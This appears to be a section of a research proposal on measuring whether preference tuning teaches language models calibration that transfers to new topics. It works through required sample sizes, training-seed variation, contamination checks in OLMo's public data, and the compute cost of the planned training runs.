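The local view and the transfer view conflict only when they concern the same measure. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of answers transferred fairly well, but the level of confidence did not. If this experiment gave the same result, the transfer view would be right about ranking, as measured by AUROC, and the local view would be right about the level of confidence. Each prediction should therefore be judged separately on the two measures.

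If either of the two preference siblings is better calibrated than the SFT sibling on new topics, with equal accuracy and a better ranking of answers, then human feedback can teach calibration that transfers. If only the scoring-rule sibling improves, then the model could have learned such calibration, but the human comparisons did not teach it.

### How many questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. For two siblings that each answer a question once, it reduces to

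$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(v_A + v_B - 2\,\text{Cov}_{AB})}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two siblings' scores on single questions, and $\text{Cov}_{AB}$ is the covariance of those scores. With a false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

Take the calibration gap, meaning average confidence minus accuracy, as the quantity to compare. A question's score is then $q - c$. If accuracy is about 70% and confidence doesn't vary much, the variance of that score is about $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Ignoring the covariance for now, detecting a 5-point difference between two siblings takes

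$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.42}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

questions per sibling in each context. This assumes that the questions are independent and that both siblings have about the same variance. It also covers only these two trained models, and not what another run of the same training might produce.

The gap is better than ECE for this calculation. ECE adds up absolute errors, so chance always raises it. With 1,300 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model at this accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.03. Chance doesn't bias the gap in this way, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so researchers should report both.

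Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different numbers:

| Situation | Questions per context |
| --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1,300 |
| Both siblings answer the same questions, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 660 |
| Related questions make the standard error 1.88 times as large | 4,700 |
| The test has to pass a correction for 50 comparisons | 2,900 |
| The aim is to show that two equal siblings differ by less than 5 points | 1,400 |

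Testing the siblings on the same questions makes the comparison more precise without requiring more data, and their scores may well have a correlation above 0.5. Miller also recommends reducing noise by sampling several answers per question or using the probability of the right answer directly, but advises against lowering the sampling temperature for this purpose. That advice matters even more here, because a lower temperature would change the probabilities being studied.

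The factor of 1.88 comes from Miller's analysis of a math benchmark that translates each problem into several languages. A model's results on translations of the same problem tend to be similar, so they provide less information than results on the same number of separate problems. The same will happen when researchers put one question into several formats. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

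Comparing every pair of the five sibling models on five tests makes 50 comparisons, of which two or three would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance would require less data than correcting for all 50.

The last row matters for any claim that calibration transferred. A difference may fail to reach significance only because the test was too small. To show that two siblings are about equally calibrated, researchers have to set a margin, here 5 points, and show that the difference lies within it. They can also run a null test, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, by comparing two samples of answers from the same model. If they find a difference there, something is wrong with the measurement.

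### How many training runs

Testing the models on more questions can't remove the differences between training runs. Kou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.032 to 0.058 for the average effect of their four runs at the largest dose. If we treat those runs as a sample of all possible runs, a standard calculation gives an interval of −0.008 to 0.093. All four effects were positive, and four runs are too few to estimate this interval precisely. But we are clearly much less certain about the effect of the training method in general than about its average effect in those four runs.

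Nobody appears to have measured how much a calibration gap varies between seeds, the random starting values of training runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the power to detect a 5-point difference with one run per sibling and 1,300 separate questions would fall from 80% to about 32%. Five runs per sibling, all answering the same 1,300 questions with a correlation of 0.5, would restore it to roughly 80%. Five seeds per sibling therefore seems a sensible minimum, but a pilot should measure the variation first.

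### Accuracy, prompts and contaminated questions

Training rewards the scoring-rule sibling and the shuffled control for right answers, so they will probably become more accurate than the others. Their raw ECE would then be lower even if their confidence had not changed. One remedy is to save each run at several points and compare versions with similar accuracy on familiar topics. Accuracy may still differ on new topics, so the researchers should also apply all three controls that Yang and colleagues proposed.

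In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the control that keeps only questions with shared outcomes retained a median of 78% of the questions and a minimum of 55%. To end up with 1,300 questions, an experiment would therefore need to start with about 1,700 at the median rate, or 2,400 at the lowest.

The base model should take the tests too, to show how much calibration there was before SFT. It needs worked examples in the prompt, so every sibling should answer each question twice, once with the same examples and once without them. The examples should come from a topic outside both training groups, so that they don't make a new topic familiar.

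Test questions may also have appeared in the training data. The siblings share their pretraining, so a question that leaked into it affects them all, and the effect largely cancels when researchers compare them. Leaked questions can still distort the results on distance from the preference data, because the model may have memorized a distant question during pretraining.

OLMo has an advantage here because its training data are public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* searched the pretraining data for passages of at least 40 words shared with its candidate documents, and removed 156 of those documents. It also found 16 of its evaluation documents in the post-training data. Most test questions are shorter than 40 words, so a search for them would have to use shorter passages and would produce more false matches.

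Inspecting the model cannot replace searching the training data. Even with a nearly identical model for comparison, the researchers identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They could tell much more easily whether a whole set of documents had been in training, and 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power. A team could therefore use this method to check a question set as a whole, but not to find and remove the questions that had leaked. Writing new questions about old facts would be safer.

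### What it would cost

Training four siblings for each of two topic groups and five seeds takes 40 runs. This is feasible because post-training takes much less compute than pretraining. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that post-training took between 0.3% and 0.5% of total training compute for three sizes of OLMo 2.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a paper from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, repeated the official post-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The training used about 862,000 examples for SFT, then about 372,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally about 30,000 and 7,500 prompts for two stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT and DPO each ran on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), and the RLVR stages on sixteen.

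They also found gaps in public recipes. The learning rates in the names of the developers' RLVR runs differ from those in the published commands, and the logs that would show which rates were used are not public. The SFT code averaged the loss by default, but the developers' own run had summed it. Small differences like these could be mistaken for an effect of the reward. The KTH researchers avoided this problem by training their own control instead of using the released chat model, and a calibration experiment should do the same.

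For larger models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, list the processor time for each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, on H100 processors. The costs below use a price of $2 per hour, the rate in *Olmo 3* (2025):

| Stage | GPU-hours for one run | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 167 | $330 |
| DPO | 225 | $450 |
| RLVR | 3,777 | $7,600 |

If each of the 40 runs took as long as that RLVR stage, the total would be about 151,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000. Short answers would lower the cost, because most of the time in RLVR goes into generating replies. The reward models and the people who compare the replies would add to the cost.

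The larger risk is how much compute it could take to get the new rewards to work. Morrison and colleagues found that development, rather than the final runs, used 97% of the compute for DPO in the Olmo 3 project and more than 90% of the compute for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that developing a recipe costs 10 to 100 times as much as the last few runs. Repeating a published recipe avoids most of this development, but nobody has published settings for the corrected reward model or the shuffled control on these models.

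A cheaper start would be to train only the preference sibling and the corrected sibling, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues have already adapted their correction to DPO. Twenty runs at 7 billion parameters would take about 4,500 GPU-hours and cost $9,000. They would measure the variation between seeds and show whether preference tuning changes calibration differently on familiar and new topics, but they couldn't test the scoring rule.
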